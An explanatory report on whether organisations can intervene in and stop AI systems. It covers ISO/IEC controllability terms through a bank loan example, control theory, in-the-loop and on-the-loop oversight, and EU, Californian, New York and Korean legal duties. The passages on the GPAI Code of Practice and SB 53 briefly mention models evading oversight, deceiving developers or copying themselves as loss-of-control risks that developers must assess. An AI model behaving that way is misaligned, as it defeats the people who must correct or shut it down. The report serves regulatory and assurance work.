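# Assessing whether an organisation can control its AI systems, and showing it to regulators and adopters

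## What does it mean to say that an AI system is controllable?

An AI system is controllable if a person, or another agent outside the system, can intervene in how it works. This matters most when something goes wrong. If a bank's lending model starts to refuse good customers, the harm grows until somebody corrects or stops the model. The same is true of a program that orders goods or sorts hospital patients without waiting for a person.

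An organisation that runs an AI system wants to know whether its staff could intervene, as do its regulator and its customers, who may be other firms deciding whether to adopt the system. Only the organisation has the code and logs and knows who is authorised to intervene and whether anyone has ever tried. Everyone else has to judge from what the organisation shows them, so it needs to be clear what the organisation means when it calls the system controllable. This is difficult because standards bodies, control engineers and AI policy researchers use "controllable" to mean different things.

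### Showing a state and taking an instruction

ISO/IEC's *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024) gives the definition closest to the practical problem. ISO and IEC, the two main international standards bodies, published this technical specification (TS 8200) in April 2024 for companies, public agencies and non-profit bodies. It defines controllability as the property that "allows a controller to intervene in the functioning of the AI system". A controllable system must meet two conditions. It must be able to represent its state to the controller, through internal parameters or observable characteristics, well enough for the controller to act on. It must also be able to accept and execute the controller's instructions, so that its state changes. A system with only a monitoring dashboard is therefore not controllable, and neither is one with only a switch, because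 nobody would know when to use it.

The remaining terms are easiest to follow with one example, a bank that automatically decides online applications for small loans. A model scores each applicant, and a program approves everyone above a threshold and refuses everyone below it. Applications for larger loans wait for a member of staff to decide.

The *controller* is whoever has authority to exercise control, which in this example is the risk officer on duty. ISO/IEC do not specify who or what does the controlling, so the controller could also be another program, such as a monitor that halts automatic decisions when refusals suddenly double. A *control point* is a part of the system's interface where the controller can apply a control. The bank's three control points are the threshold setting, a switch that turns automatic decisions off, and the approval step for large loans. The *span of control*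 is the set of control points that serve a particular purpose. For stopping wrongful refusals of small loans, it contains the threshold and the switch but not the approval step.

At six in the evening the risk officer hands over to a colleague in another office. In this *transfer of control*, she releases the control points and he takes them over. The handover doesn't change the loans, but if she logs off before he logs on, nobody holds the control points for some minutes.

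Suppose he then sees refusals climbing and turns automatic decisions off, so that every new application waits in a queue for staff. This is the bank's *safe state*, a state that neither has nor leads to unwanted consequences or loss of control. A safe state does not have to be a full shutdown, since taking the website offline could harm an applicant with a deadline. ISO/IEC also count uncertain states as unsafe, so if the bank cannot tell whether somebody changed the threshold overnight, it has to treat the system as unsafe until it finds out.

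The *cost of control* covers the resources an intervention uses, such as the time staff spend working through the queue, and its effects on the outside world, such as applicants giving up waiting and taking a more expensive loan elsewhere. This cost is one reason an organisation may not use a control that exists on paper.

Suppose the connection between the officer's console and the scoring server fails while the server goes on sending out refusals. The system is then in an *out-of-control state*, meaning an unsafe state in which it cannot listen for instructions or cannot execute them. Whether a system is in this state does not depend on whether its decisions are right. Even if the model refused the wrong people, the system would not be out of control as long as the officer could stop it at any moment.

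ISO/IEC recommend that designers choose states which mean something to the business, last long enough to test, are visible to qualified staff (in logs, for example) and have defined operations for entering them. The lending system's "automatic" and "queue only" states easily meet these criteria. The system can also be slightly unfair to the self-employed, which is perhaps its most harmful condition, but no gauge displays this and no command produces it. A system can therefore report all its official states accurately without showing the controller what matters.

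The other gap in the definition is that it sets no deadline, although ISO/IEC write in their introduction that a transfer of control should ideally happen within reasonable limits of time. Manheim and Homewood (2025) point out in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* that control fails when the time to harm is shorter than the control system's reaction time or, where a person is involved, shorter than the time that person needs to understand and react. Time to harm runs from the start of a fault until nobody can prevent its harm any longer. A switch that takes an hour to reach is an adequate control for loans that the bank pays out after three days, but not for loans that it pays out in seconds.

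### The older meaning from control theory

Engineers were using the word "controllable" decades before anyone applied it to AI. In control theory, which studies how to steer a system that changes over time by choosing its inputs, a system is controllable if suitable inputs can take it from any starting state to any other state within a finite time. Liu and Barabási (2015), in *Control Principles of Complex Networks*, trace this definition to a 1963 paper by Rudolf Kalman. It is a far stronger requirement than the one in TS 8200, because the risk officer would have to be able to put her system into every possible state, when she only needs to get it into one safe state.

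In return for being so strict, the definition comes with an exact test, at least for linear systems whose rules stay fixed. Write such a system as

dx/dt = Ax + Bu

where x lists the N state variables, u lists the inputs, the matrix A records how the variables affect one another, and the matrix B records which variables the inputs reach directly. Kalman's rank condition is that the matrix

C = [B, AB, A²B, …, Aᴺ⁻¹B]

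must have rank N, which means that its columns point in N independent directions. The columns of B are the directions in which the inputs push the system at once. Those of AB are the directions in which that push arrives after passing through the system's own links one time, those of A²B after two times, and so on. If all these together do not fill the N-dimensional space of states, some states stay out of reach whatever the input.

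Two rooms are enough to see it fail. Let x₁ and x₂ be their temperatures relative to the air outside. Both rooms leak heat, and a unit that can heat or cool stands in the first room. If the wall between them insulates perfectly, then

dx₁/dt = −x₁ + u
dx₂/dt = −x₂

Here B is the column (1, 0) and AB is the column (−1, 0). Both point along the first variable, so C has rank 1 where it would need rank 2, and the system is uncontrollable. This agrees with common sense: the unit cannot warm a room that its heat never enters. Open a door between the rooms and the equations might become

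dx₁/dt = −2x₁ + x₂ + u
dx₂/dt = x₁ − 2x₂

Now AB is (−2, 1), which points in a different direction from B, so the rank is 2 and the system is controllable. A suitable input can bring the rooms to any pair of temperatures at some moment, but for some pairs no input can keep them there.

A control can reach every part of a system without making the system controllable. In an example from Liu and Barabási, one input drives a central variable, which in turn drives two others. The signal reaches all three, but the two outer variables always move in step, so no input can set them independently. The system stays uncontrollable until one of them gets its own signal. The bank's master switch has the same weakness. It reaches both approvals and refusals, but the officer cannot use it to stop the refusals without also stopping the approvals.

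### Why nobody can simply compute it for a learned model

A provider would struggle to run Kalman's test on its model and publish the rank, because the test is for linear systems and these models are highly nonlinear. Engineers can often treat a nonlinear system as linear close to a resting point, such as the upright position of a stick balanced on a palm. But the approximation holds only nearby, and a conversation with a chatbot has no obvious resting point. Size is also a problem. Liu and Barabási report that no scalable algorithm exists for finding the rank in large networks, and that the calculation is very sensitive to rounding errors because it involves powers of the matrix up to N−1.

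They also list what a control theorist would have to know: an accurate wiring diagram, the rules by which the parts interact, and the exact parameters. A developer has every weight of its own model, but once the model is in open use, its behaviour also depends on users, documents and other programs that the developer has never seen. Drawing on the same early work by Kalman, Manheim and Homewood argue that controllability relies on a known system and sufficient feedback, and that designing controls to limit failures becomes impossible where the context changes or nothing constrains the scope of action. This is a fair warning about controls that have to steer a system, but it goes too far for those that only halt it, since cutting the power works without any theory of what the system was doing.

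One can still estimate by sampling what it is impractical to derive. Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *GenCtrl*, treat a dialogue with a generative model as a control process in which the user's prompts are the inputs and some measurable feature of the answer, such as its length, is the output. From one opening message they sample many prompts and record which outputs occur; this is the reachable set. They repeat the exercise from many openings and keep the outputs that turned up every time, which gives an estimate of the controllable set. The method needs no knowledge of the model's internals, and it comes with a bound on the number of samples. With N possible categories of output, it takes

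m ≥ max(N, log(δ/N) / log(1−p))

samples from one opening to find, with confidence 1−δ, every category that occurs with probability at least p. For ten categories, 95% confidence and p = 0.05, that is 104 samples.

In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues asked three small language models, of three to four billion parameters, for stories at a given level of formality between 0 and 1, and told each model after every attempt how far off it was. Without worked examples in the prompt, none of the three could reach the full range within five turns. With five examples, only two could. Larger models did better, but even one with 14 billion parameters missed the requested level by about 0.25 on average, where random answers would miss by about 0.33. The strongest current models are far more capable, so these figures are weak evidence about them. Cheng and colleagues also state that their method's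 guarantee holds only for the prompts, the measurement and the openings that the tester chose, a limit that will apply to stronger models too. A bank therefore cannot rely on a result obtained from a travel agent's chatbot, even if the underlying model is the same.

The experiment also showed that the two models covering the whole range of formality were not equally good at giving users the level they had asked for. So even if some prompt will produce a result, asking for that result may not produce it.

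### When "controllable" means "does as intended"

In AI policy, the word often refers to this second matter. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) proposed safety standards for the most capable general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks and which others build into their own systems. One of these standards was an assessment of controllability, which the paper defines as "the extent to which the model reliably does what its user or developer intends". This would involve testing whether users find the outputs appropriate and helpful, whether the model invents facts or produces toxic text unprompted, whether it refuses harmful requests and keeps refusing when someone tries to trick it, and whether it could deceive its evaluators. None of these tests checks whether someone can stop the model. The paper also says developers should be able to roll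 back a deployed model at short notice, but it puts this under monitoring after release, not under controllability.

A system can have either property without the other. Suppose the bank's model has learned from poor data to refuse creditworthy self-employed people. It does not do what the bank intends, so its controllability is low in Anderljung and colleagues' sense. But the officer can see the refusals and can send every application to the queue within seconds, so the system is controllable under TS 8200. Conversely, a good open-weight model, whose developer has published its weights for anyone to download and run, may do what its users want nearly every time. But once other people are running their own copies, the developer will generally have no oversight of them, as Manheim and Homewood note. The developer also has no switch that would stop those copies.

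The two senses overlap when the control works through the model itself. If the only way to stop a software agent is to send it a message asking it to stop, the stop is only as reliable as the model is at following instructions. If the stop instead cuts the agent's access to the payment system, it depends little on the model's reliability. ISO/IEC's account favours control from outside the model. It holds that an AI system does not control itself, and that a controllable one is two systems joined together: one that implements the AI and one that implements the control. An organisation that shows a regulator high scores for following instructions has therefore given evidence of reliability, but has not yet shown that its stop mechanism works.

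In *Controllable AI*, Kieseberg, Weippl and colleagues (2023) rely heavily on the ability to intervene as a substitute for reliability. They assume that no AI system deserves trust, and call for methods to detect malfunctions and regain control, or at least to remove the AI component. They treat being able to explain the model's decisions as useful but not required, and would not give up ten percentage points of accuracy in a cancer detector to get it. Instead, they suggest, among other things, sanity checks that catch impossible results and comparison with a second model trained on different data.

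This position is attractive to anyone who has to use a model that nobody fully understands, but it relies heavily on detecting faults. Sanity checks catch absurd outputs, but each refusal of a self-employed applicant looks ordinary, and only the pattern is wrong. An organisation that cannot count on noticing such a fault still needs evidence that the model rarely commits it. Emergency overrides can also weaken security. Kieseberg and colleagues are willing to build them in, but acknowledge that most security researchers would call a backdoor of this kind a weakness. Somebody other than the controller could also use it, so the word "authorised" is important in ISO/IEC's definition of a controller.

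"Control" and "controllability" have other meanings in neighbouring fields. ISO/IEC note that their guidance on AI risk management uses "control" for an organisation's ability to influence or restrict risky activities, so a long list of "controls" may contain nothing that acts on the system itself. In the car-safety standard ISO 26262, controllability is the ability to avoid harm through the driver's timely reactions (Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues, 2026, *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles*). The TS 8200 sense is the one that fits the question of whether people can correct or stop an AI system, and "reliability" is a clearer name for what Anderljung and colleagues want to measure.

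### Control and oversight

Controllability is a property of the system, while human oversight is work that an organisation assigns to people, who monitor the system and intervene to reduce its risks. ISO/IEC call controllability "a technical prerequisite of human oversight". If the bank gives its risk officer a screen that she can read but not act on, she cannot do the job of overseer. But a system can be controllable without oversight, for example if the bank builds an excellent switch and appoints nobody to watch the system.

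Manheim and Homewood distinguish control from oversight slightly differently. For them, control is operational. It happens before or during the system's operation and aims to prevent failures. Oversight happens at the level of governance, after the event, or both, and often works by detecting, repairing or deterring failures. For example, a dose limit programmed into a hospital infusion pump is control, while a right to have a person reconsider an automated refusal is oversight. That right helps only to the extent that the refusal can be reversed, and it does little for an applicant who wins her appeal after the house has gone to another buyer.

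Manheim and Homewood's distinction between oversight and control is not perfectly clean. They also describe an "active" oversight in which a person watches in real time and steps in, which sounds much like control. They reply that all preventive oversight ultimately needs control, so watching counts as oversight and stepping in counts as control, even when one person does both within a few seconds. The label also depends on where the system's boundary lies. They present the same factory line first as an automated process overseen by a separate quality inspector, then as a single system with a human inside it. They leave the choice to management, but they want the documentation to state how people supervise the system, for which risks, and how that supervision could fail. An outsider who reads "subject to human control" needs to know where the organisation has drawn the system's boundary.

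### In the loop and on the loop

Organisations often describe people's role in controlling an AI system by saying that a human is "in the loop" or "on the loop". Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, distinguish the two by what would happen without the person. A human is in the loop if the process cannot produce a decision without that person's contribution, and on the loop if the process produces decisions by default but the person can prevent, change or override them. Changing a single setting can move someone from in the loop to on the loop, for example when a system that used to wait for approval now acts unless somebody vetoes within a minute.

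The bank has both arrangements. Its officer must approve each large loan (a gate), while small loans go through unless she stops them (a switch). If she is called away or isn't paying attention, the large loans are delayed, but the small ones still go through, including any she should have stopped.

A gate is not necessarily the safer choice, because it guarantees only that somebody acted, and the act may be a reflex. Manheim and Homewood describe processes in which a person just ticks a box, giving "a veneer of human oversight" to an essentially automatic process. Baum and Laux agree that a person who clicks "approve" on everything without judgement is in the loop but not overseeing anything. For them, a human overseer is someone who is systematically prepared, and in a position, to monitor the system and intervene to reduce its risks substantially. This is a demanding version of the role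 on the loop, and a well-prepared person at a switch may protect people better than a bored person at a gate.

It also matters when the person on the loop can act. Baum and Laux distinguish watching in real time, reviewing periodically and setting limits in advance. Only real-time intervention can change a decision under way. If the bank's officer reads the log each Friday, she can improve next week's decisions but cannot help Tuesday's applicants. Some functions happen too fast for a person to intervene in real time. A self-driving car may wait for its driver to confirm a lane change, and may choose its own route unless the driver overrules it, but it performs an emergency stop faster than any driver could correct. A person can still adjust the sensitivity of the brakes beforehand, perhaps within a range fixed by law.

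One person often holds several of these roles, as the driver and the bank's officer do. Baum and Laux see a conflict in this, because someone who helps run a process is badly placed to judge it from a distance. Where a second person on the spot is not feasible, they suggest giving the independent check to someone at another level, who reviews the overall pattern of decisions and has no part in making them.

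## What will the law require organisations to show, and from when?

From 2 December 2027, the EU AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) will require a company that sells an AI system for scoring loan applicants to show that people can oversee the system, override it and stop it. The abilities that the Act's article on human oversight requires for overseers are close to what ISO/IEC mean by "controllability", though the article does not use that word. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have different duties, some of which already apply in the EU and in California.

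Suppose the bank from the earlier example bought its scoring model from a software company. The company is then the provider, and the bank is an adopter, which the Act calls a "deployer". If the bank had developed the model itself, it would have the duties of both provider and deployer.

### Which systems, and from when

High-risk systems fall into two groups. Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses, such as hiring, exam marking and border control. It also includes systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness, as Leaseurope, the leasing industry's federation, noted in *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026). Annex I lists EU laws on products such as medical devices, toys and lifts. An AI system is high-risk under Annex I if it is such a product, or a safety component of one, and the product law requires an outside body to assess the product.

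The bank could not avoid these rules by having an employee confirm every refusal. The law firm Arthur Cox notes that under the European Commission's draft guidelines on classification (May 2026), human involvement does not affect a system's classification, because it does not change the system's purpose or area of use. The draft guidelines are not binding, and the Commission still has to issue guidelines on the high-risk requirements themselves.

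The duties for Annex III systems were originally due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the start to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. According to its recitals, the start was delayed because technical standards and national authorities were late. Accounts of when the EU adopted the regulation differ because several steps could count as adoption. Parliament adopted its position on 16 June 2026, and the Council decided on 29 June. The regulation was signed on 8 July, which is the date it bears. The Official Journal published it on 24 July, and it entered into force on 27 July.

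Many high-risk systems will be exempt even after these dates, because the Act will not apply to those already on the market when the duties start unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Under the European Union's 2026 amendments, the relevant date is when the provider sold or put into service the first unit of that type and model. If the software company sells its scoring model to one bank in November 2027, it can still sell the same design to other banks in 2030 without showing any of what follows. Providers and adopters of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A private adopter that buys an older design may therefore get no legally required evidence of oversight.

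### What the overseers must be able to do

The provider owes the main duty. *Article 14*, in the European Commission's current edition of the Act, requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. The provider can build in oversight measures, identify measures for the adopter to carry out, or do both. It must supply the system in a way that gives the assigned overseers five abilities, "as appropriate and proportionate". This qualification lets a provider do less for a system with little risk or autonomy, but a provider that leaves out an ability should be ready to explain why.

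Overseers must be able to understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations, and to monitor it well enough to detect and address anomalies. For the bank's risk officer, this could mean knowing that the training data contained few self-employed people, and having a display that breaks refusals down by occupation so she can see whether this weakness is affecting decisions.

They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Under Article 14, this applies particularly to systems that advise human decision-makers, as the bank's model does for large loans. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier examine what they call an asymmetric division of responsibility for this bias between providers and adopters. The provider has to enable awareness, but the bank decides how many applications an employee handles in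 an hour and whether employees must write a justification when they reject the model's advice. The legal wording is also weak, since a person can be aware of automation bias and still approve everything. A provider could argue that an on-screen warning satisfies the requirement, although a warning is no evidence that anyone catches more errors.

Interpreting the output correctly is a separate ability. If the model gives an applicant a score of 640, the officer has to know whether the score represents a probability of default or only a rank among applicants, and how inaccurate it can be. Article 14 refers to the interpretation tools and methods available, so it does not require the provider to explain every step inside the model. Article 86 gives applicants their own right to an explanation of the system's role in certain decisions that significantly affect them.

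The overseer must be able, "in any particular situation", to decide against using the system or to disregard, override or reverse its output. At the bank, an employee must be able to approve an applicant whom the model has refused. An override button is of little use if a manager who discourages overrides must sign off on each one, or if the bank reviews refusals only after the applicant has borrowed elsewhere.

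Finally, the overseer must be able to intervene in the system's operation or interrupt it through a "stop" button or similar procedure that halts it in a safe state. This rules out a switch that cuts the power and leaves some applications neither decided nor queued. The bank's "queue only" setting would probably qualify, although it has no physical button.

Like the ISO/IEC definition, Article 14 sets no time within which the system must halt, but it does require oversight measures to be commensurate with the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The most natural reading is that oversight is not effective if stopping the system takes longer than the harm takes to occur. Because the Act gives no figure, the provider has to work out a time limit from its own analysis of the risks.

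Adopters of systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric features must also have at least two competent people separately verify an identification before acting on it. EU or national law can lift this requirement for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where that law treats two checks as disproportionate.

### What the adopter owes

Even if a provider supplies all five abilities, the bank can waste them, for example by giving the console to a trainee. *Article 26*, in the European Commission's edition, therefore requires the adopter to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. The adopter is free to organise its own staff and resources to do this.

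This duty is stricter than the Act's general rule on AI literacy, which the EU softened in 2026. That rule now requires organisations only to take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, without guaranteeing that any individual reaches a particular level. The bank could meet the general rule with an online course for everyone, but the officer at the console would still have to be competent for her task.

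The adopter must use and monitor the system according to the provider's instructions. To the extent that it controls the input data, it must ensure the data are relevant and sufficiently representative. If it has reason to believe that using the system as instructed may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and, without undue delay, inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority (the public body that polices products on the market). The bank would have to stop using its system in such a case, even if the resulting backlog of applicants was costly.

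Adopters such as banks that are subject to EU rules on the internal governance of financial institutions fulfil the monitoring obligation by complying with those rules, and they keep the system's logs in their financial documentation. An inspector would therefore look for much of the evidence in a bank's ordinary governance files. The exemption mentions monitoring but not suspension, so a bank would be unwise to rely on it to keep a dangerous system running.

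Article 26 also requires adopters to tell people when they use an Annex III system to make or help make decisions about them. Employers must inform affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at the workplace. Public authorities may not use a system that must be registered in the EU database if they find that it is unregistered.

For credit scoring, Article 27 also requires the bank to assess the effects on fundamental rights before first use. The assessment must describe how the bank will implement human oversight and what it will do if the risks materialise. The 2026 amendments let the bank refer to its data protection assessment instead of repeating the same material, so a reader may need both documents to follow the argument.

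### The records behind the claim

Most of the evidence for oversight will come from the provider's other duties. Under Article 9, it must run a risk-management process throughout the system's life. It must identify foreseeable risks, adopt measures against them and test the system against metrics and probabilistic thresholds defined beforehand. A time limit for stopping the system belongs among these thresholds. The software company might allow five minutes from the first alarm to the "queue only" state, and then measure how often trained staff meet that limit. If it chose the limit after seeing the results, the test would be weak evidence that five minutes is fast enough.

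Article 11 requires the provider to prepare technical documentation before the system goes on sale. The documentation must demonstrate compliance and give authorities and outside assessors the information they need, clearly and comprehensively. Annex IV prescribes the contents, which include an assessment of the oversight measures needed under Article 14, and dated and signed test reports. Smaller companies may use a simplified form, which the Commission must design and outside assessors must accept.

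Article 12 also requires the system to record events automatically, in logs that help people identify risky situations and monitor the system's operation. The provider and the adopter must each keep the logs they control for a suitable period, normally at least six months. Article 12 does not expressly require every system to log each override or the time between a stop command and the halt. A provider that wants to prove later that somebody could intervene in time should record both, along with who gave the command.

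After the sale, the provider must collect and analyse data on how the system performs, following a monitoring plan that is part of the technical documentation. The European Union no longer intends to impose a binding template for this plan. The Commission must instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027, three months before the first high-risk duties start.

*Article 73*, in the European Commission's edition, requires the provider to report a serious incident as soon as it has established a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The report is due within 15 days of the provider or, where applicable, the adopter becoming aware of the incident. The limit is ten days for a death, and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider must also investigate,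 but it must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. Otherwise, a company that quickly retrained a faulty model could destroy the evidence of what was wrong with it.

The adopter must inform the provider immediately, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities. If it cannot reach the provider, it takes over the provider's reporting duties. Under the European Commission's draft guidance of September 2025, the adopter takes over when the provider has not answered within 24 hours, according to the law firm Freshfields.

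Under the Act, losing control of a system is a serious incident only if it leads to certain harms, such as serious damage to health or property or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. If the bank's switch fails for an hour and no such harm follows, nobody has to report it under Article 73, even though an assessor of controllability would want to know about the failure.

The reporting duty in *Article 73* starts on 2 August 2026, according to the copy on artificialintelligenceact.eu, and the 2026 delay does not cover the chapter that contains this article. But the delay does cover Article 6, which determines which systems are high-risk. Until Article 6 applies, it is hard to see which providers the reporting duty could bind.

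### Who checks the provider's work

Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must take it through a conformity assessment. For the bank's scoring model, the provider does this itself. *Article 43*, in the European Commission's edition, prescribes "internal control", which involves no outside body, for every Annex III category except biometrics. The provider verifies its own quality management system, compares its technical documentation with the Act's requirements and checks that its design process and later monitoring match the documentation. It then signs an EU declaration of conformity and takes responsibility for the result. From this declaration, the bank learns that the provider believes the stop works and is prepared to be held to that, but not whether anyone else has tested the stop.

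Providers of biometric systems can choose between internal control and assessment by a notified body, an outside assessor designated by a member state, only if they have fully applied harmonised standards for the Act's requirements, or have applied the common specifications that the Commission can adopt in their place. Otherwise, they must use a notified body.

AI in regulated products follows the assessment procedure of the product law, with the AI Act's requirements added. The European Union's 2026 amendments make clear that this assessment covers the quality management system. If a notified body takes part, the Act's Annex VII lets it demand further evidence and run its own tests when it is not satisfied with the provider's tests. A notified body may therefore independently test the stop function of an AI component in a medical device, but not that of a model that decides on thousands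 of loans a day. Some product laws let manufacturers assess their own products if they apply harmonised standards. Manufacturers keep this option for products with high-risk AI if they also apply standards or common specifications that cover all the AI Act's requirements.

Two further changes affect products. The EU has removed machinery from the products to which the Act's requirements apply directly, and the Commission must write corresponding requirements into the machinery rules by 2 August 2028. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must also specify where other product laws already give equal or better protection, so that providers need not meet the same requirement twice. It could limit Article 14, among other provisions, on this basis. A manufacturer preparing evidence of oversight for a lift or medical device therefore cannot yet be certain which law's wording it must match.

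The European Union also put the Commission's AI Office in charge of supervising many AI systems built by the same provider as their underlying general-purpose model. If such a system needs outside assessment before it goes on sale, the Commission is responsible for the assessment and assigns the tests to notified bodies. This does not add an outside assessment for systems that providers are allowed to assess themselves.

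A system must be assessed again if it is substantially modified. A system that continues to learn may change without a new assessment if the provider determined the changes in advance and documented them at the first assessment. The Commission can also extend outside assessment to the remaining Annex III categories, but must first consider how well internal control has worked and whether notified bodies have the capacity.

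### Which standards a provider can rely on

Article 14 is worded generally, and providers would find it easier to meet if they could follow a detailed standard. A European standard becomes harmonised under the Act once the Official Journal cites it. A provider that follows the standard is then presumed to comply with the requirements it covers, although an authority can still show that the system falls short.

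One relevant standard, EN 18286:2026 on quality management, has reached this stage. The Commission announced on 19 October 2026 that the Official Journal had cited it, according to *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) on the Spanish engineering portal Ingenieros.es. The standard helps providers meet Article 17, which requires written procedures for matters such as design, testing and incident reporting. A company can follow all of these procedures and still build a stop function that takes too long to work, so a quality management certificate is poor evidence that overseers can intervene.

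The standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, was still a draft in public enquiry in autumn 2026. Following a draft gives a provider no presumption of compliance. Neither does following the ISO/IEC specification on controllability, because it is not a European harmonised standard. Both documents can still help a provider design its tests.

If the oversight standard is not ready in time, the consequences will depend on the system. The software company can still assess its credit-scoring model itself, with no added outside scrutiny, but it will have to argue from the wording of Article 14 that the model complies, and an authority may read that wording differently. A biometrics provider will have to use a notified body unless the Commission adopts common specifications. A manufacturer whose right to assess itself depends on standards will need an outside assessment.

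How the standards are developed is also under dispute. In *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on 27 November, European Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho called on the Commission to make the standards organisations' work more transparent. These organisations will in practice define much of what "effectively overseen" means, so outsiders have good reason to want to see how they decide.

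### The most capable general-purpose models

A general-purpose model has no single use for which a provider could design a stop button, so the AI Act has separate rules for models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk when a developer has used more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train a model. Developers of these models must evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and tampering. These rules have applied since August 2025 and became enforceable on 2 August 2026, as Euronews reported in *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026).

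Developers can show that they comply by following the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025. The Code is voluntary and gives no presumption of conformity, but developers may rely on it because the Commission has assessed it as adequate. Developers that do not sign it must show that they comply in another way.

The Code's chapter on safety and security names loss of control as one of four systemic risks that every signatory must assess. The others are cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The chapter describes loss of control much as this report does, as people no longer being able to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. A signatory must look for capabilities and tendencies in its model that could lead to this, such as evading oversight, deceiving people or copying itself. The signatory defines in advance how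 much risk it will accept, compares the results with that level while leaving a safety margin, and explains in a report to the AI Office why it considers the model safe enough to release.

The developer must also name the people responsible for risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that the Code requires developers to assign responsibility for overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. The people given these responsibilities need adequate staff, money, information and computing power.

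All this gives a regulator more to read than the declaration for a credit-scoring system, but it may contain less about stopping the model. A developer can argue that the risk is acceptable because its model lacks the ability to evade control, without measuring how quickly anyone could shut the model down. That argument weakens as models become more capable, and the developer then has to rely more on evidence that its monitoring and shutdown procedures work.

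California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since 1 January 2026. Its strictest duties apply to developers with annual revenues above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. These developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. One such risk is that a model evades the control of its developer or user and thereby contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage. The framework must also cover models used only internally, including the risk that they circumvent oversight. By default, developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of internal use every three months.

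SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days of discovery and within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. These incidents include loss of control that causes death or bodily injury. They also include deception by a model that undermines its developer's controls or monitoring, if this materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. California can therefore learn of some failures before anyone is harmed, whereas Article 73 does not require reports that early for high-risk systems in the EU. General-purpose models in the EU have a separate incident-reporting duty, and the law firm Latham & Watkins points out that the Commission's draft guidance on high-risk incidents does not address it.

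New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, and amendments in 2026 brought it close to California's SB 53, with a similar revenue threshold and a requirement to publish a framework. Developers must report a safety incident within 72 hours, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them. Both states require developers to publish an account of how they manage the risk, which others can later compare with their conduct, but neither requires them to demonstrate a shutdown to an outside assessor.

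### South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act has applied since 22 January 2026 and covers ordinary systems as well as very large models. Companies that offer "high-impact" AI, whose listed fields include loan screening, must provide for human supervision, manage risks and document their safety and reliability measures. Unlike Article 14 of the EU AI Act, the Korean act does not divide supervision into separate abilities, so companies have more freedom to decide what to show. Developers of AI systems above a threshold of training compute must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, and have a process for monitoring and responding to safety incidents. The science ministry announced a grace period of at least a year before it would impose fines. Under the ministry's guidance, whether a person takes part in the final decision affects whether a system counts as high-impact,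 but it has no bearing on whether a system is high-risk under the EU's draft guidelines. The same loan system could therefore be high-risk in the EU and fall outside the strictest Korean duties.

### From duties to evidence

The right-hand column of the table lists findings that would be directly relevant to each duty and that an organisation could produce with its own staff and system. None of these laws specifically requires them.

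| Duty | Who owes it | Finding that would serve as evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Let overseers understand and monitor the system (Article 14) | Provider | Typical overseers, using only the manual and the normal display, recognise faults that testers have planted |
| Keep overseers aware of automation bias (Article 14) | Provider; the adopter controls working conditions | The share of deliberately wrong outputs that overseers reject under a normal workload |
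| Let overseers interpret outputs (Article 14) | Provider | Overseers correctly explain what sample outputs mean and how uncertain they are |
| Let overseers override outputs (Article 14) | Provider | Overrides in trial cases change the actual decision before it takes effect |
| Let overseers stop the system (Article 14) | Provider | Measured times from alarm to safe state, including failed attempts, compared with the time to harm |
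| Have two people verify a remote biometric identification (Article 14) | Provider designs the measure; adopter carries it out | Logs show two separate confirmations before any action |
| Assign competent overseers with authority and support (Article 26) | Adopter | In an unannounced drill, the person on duty stops the system without asking for permission |
| Monitor the system and suspend risky use (Article 26) | Adopter | Records show who noticed a warning sign, when they suspended use and whom they informed |
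| Manage risks (Article 9) | Provider | A reasoned estimate of the time to harm, with test limits that predate the results |
| Document compliance (Article 11) | Provider | An assessor can repeat the oversight tests from the documentation and gets similar results |
| Record events and keep logs (Articles 12, 19 and 26) | Provider and adopter | An outsider can reconstruct a past intervention, with times and names, from the logs |
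| Report serious incidents (Articles 26 and 73) | Adopter informs; provider reports | A rehearsed report passes from adopter to provider to authority within the deadline |
| Assess and reduce the risk of loss of control (Code of Practice) | Signatory developer | Evaluation results that stay below a risk level set in advance, plus tests of monitoring and shutdown |
| Publish and follow a risk framework; report critical incidents (SB 53, and the RAISE Act from 2027) | Large developer | Internal records show that staff followed the published framework and that monitoring caught staged attempts to evade it |
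| Supervise high-impact AI and document safety measures (AI Basic Act) | Company offering the AI | Dated records of supervision, including cases in which a supervisor corrected or stopped the system |

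## How can an organisation test whether it can intervene in time?

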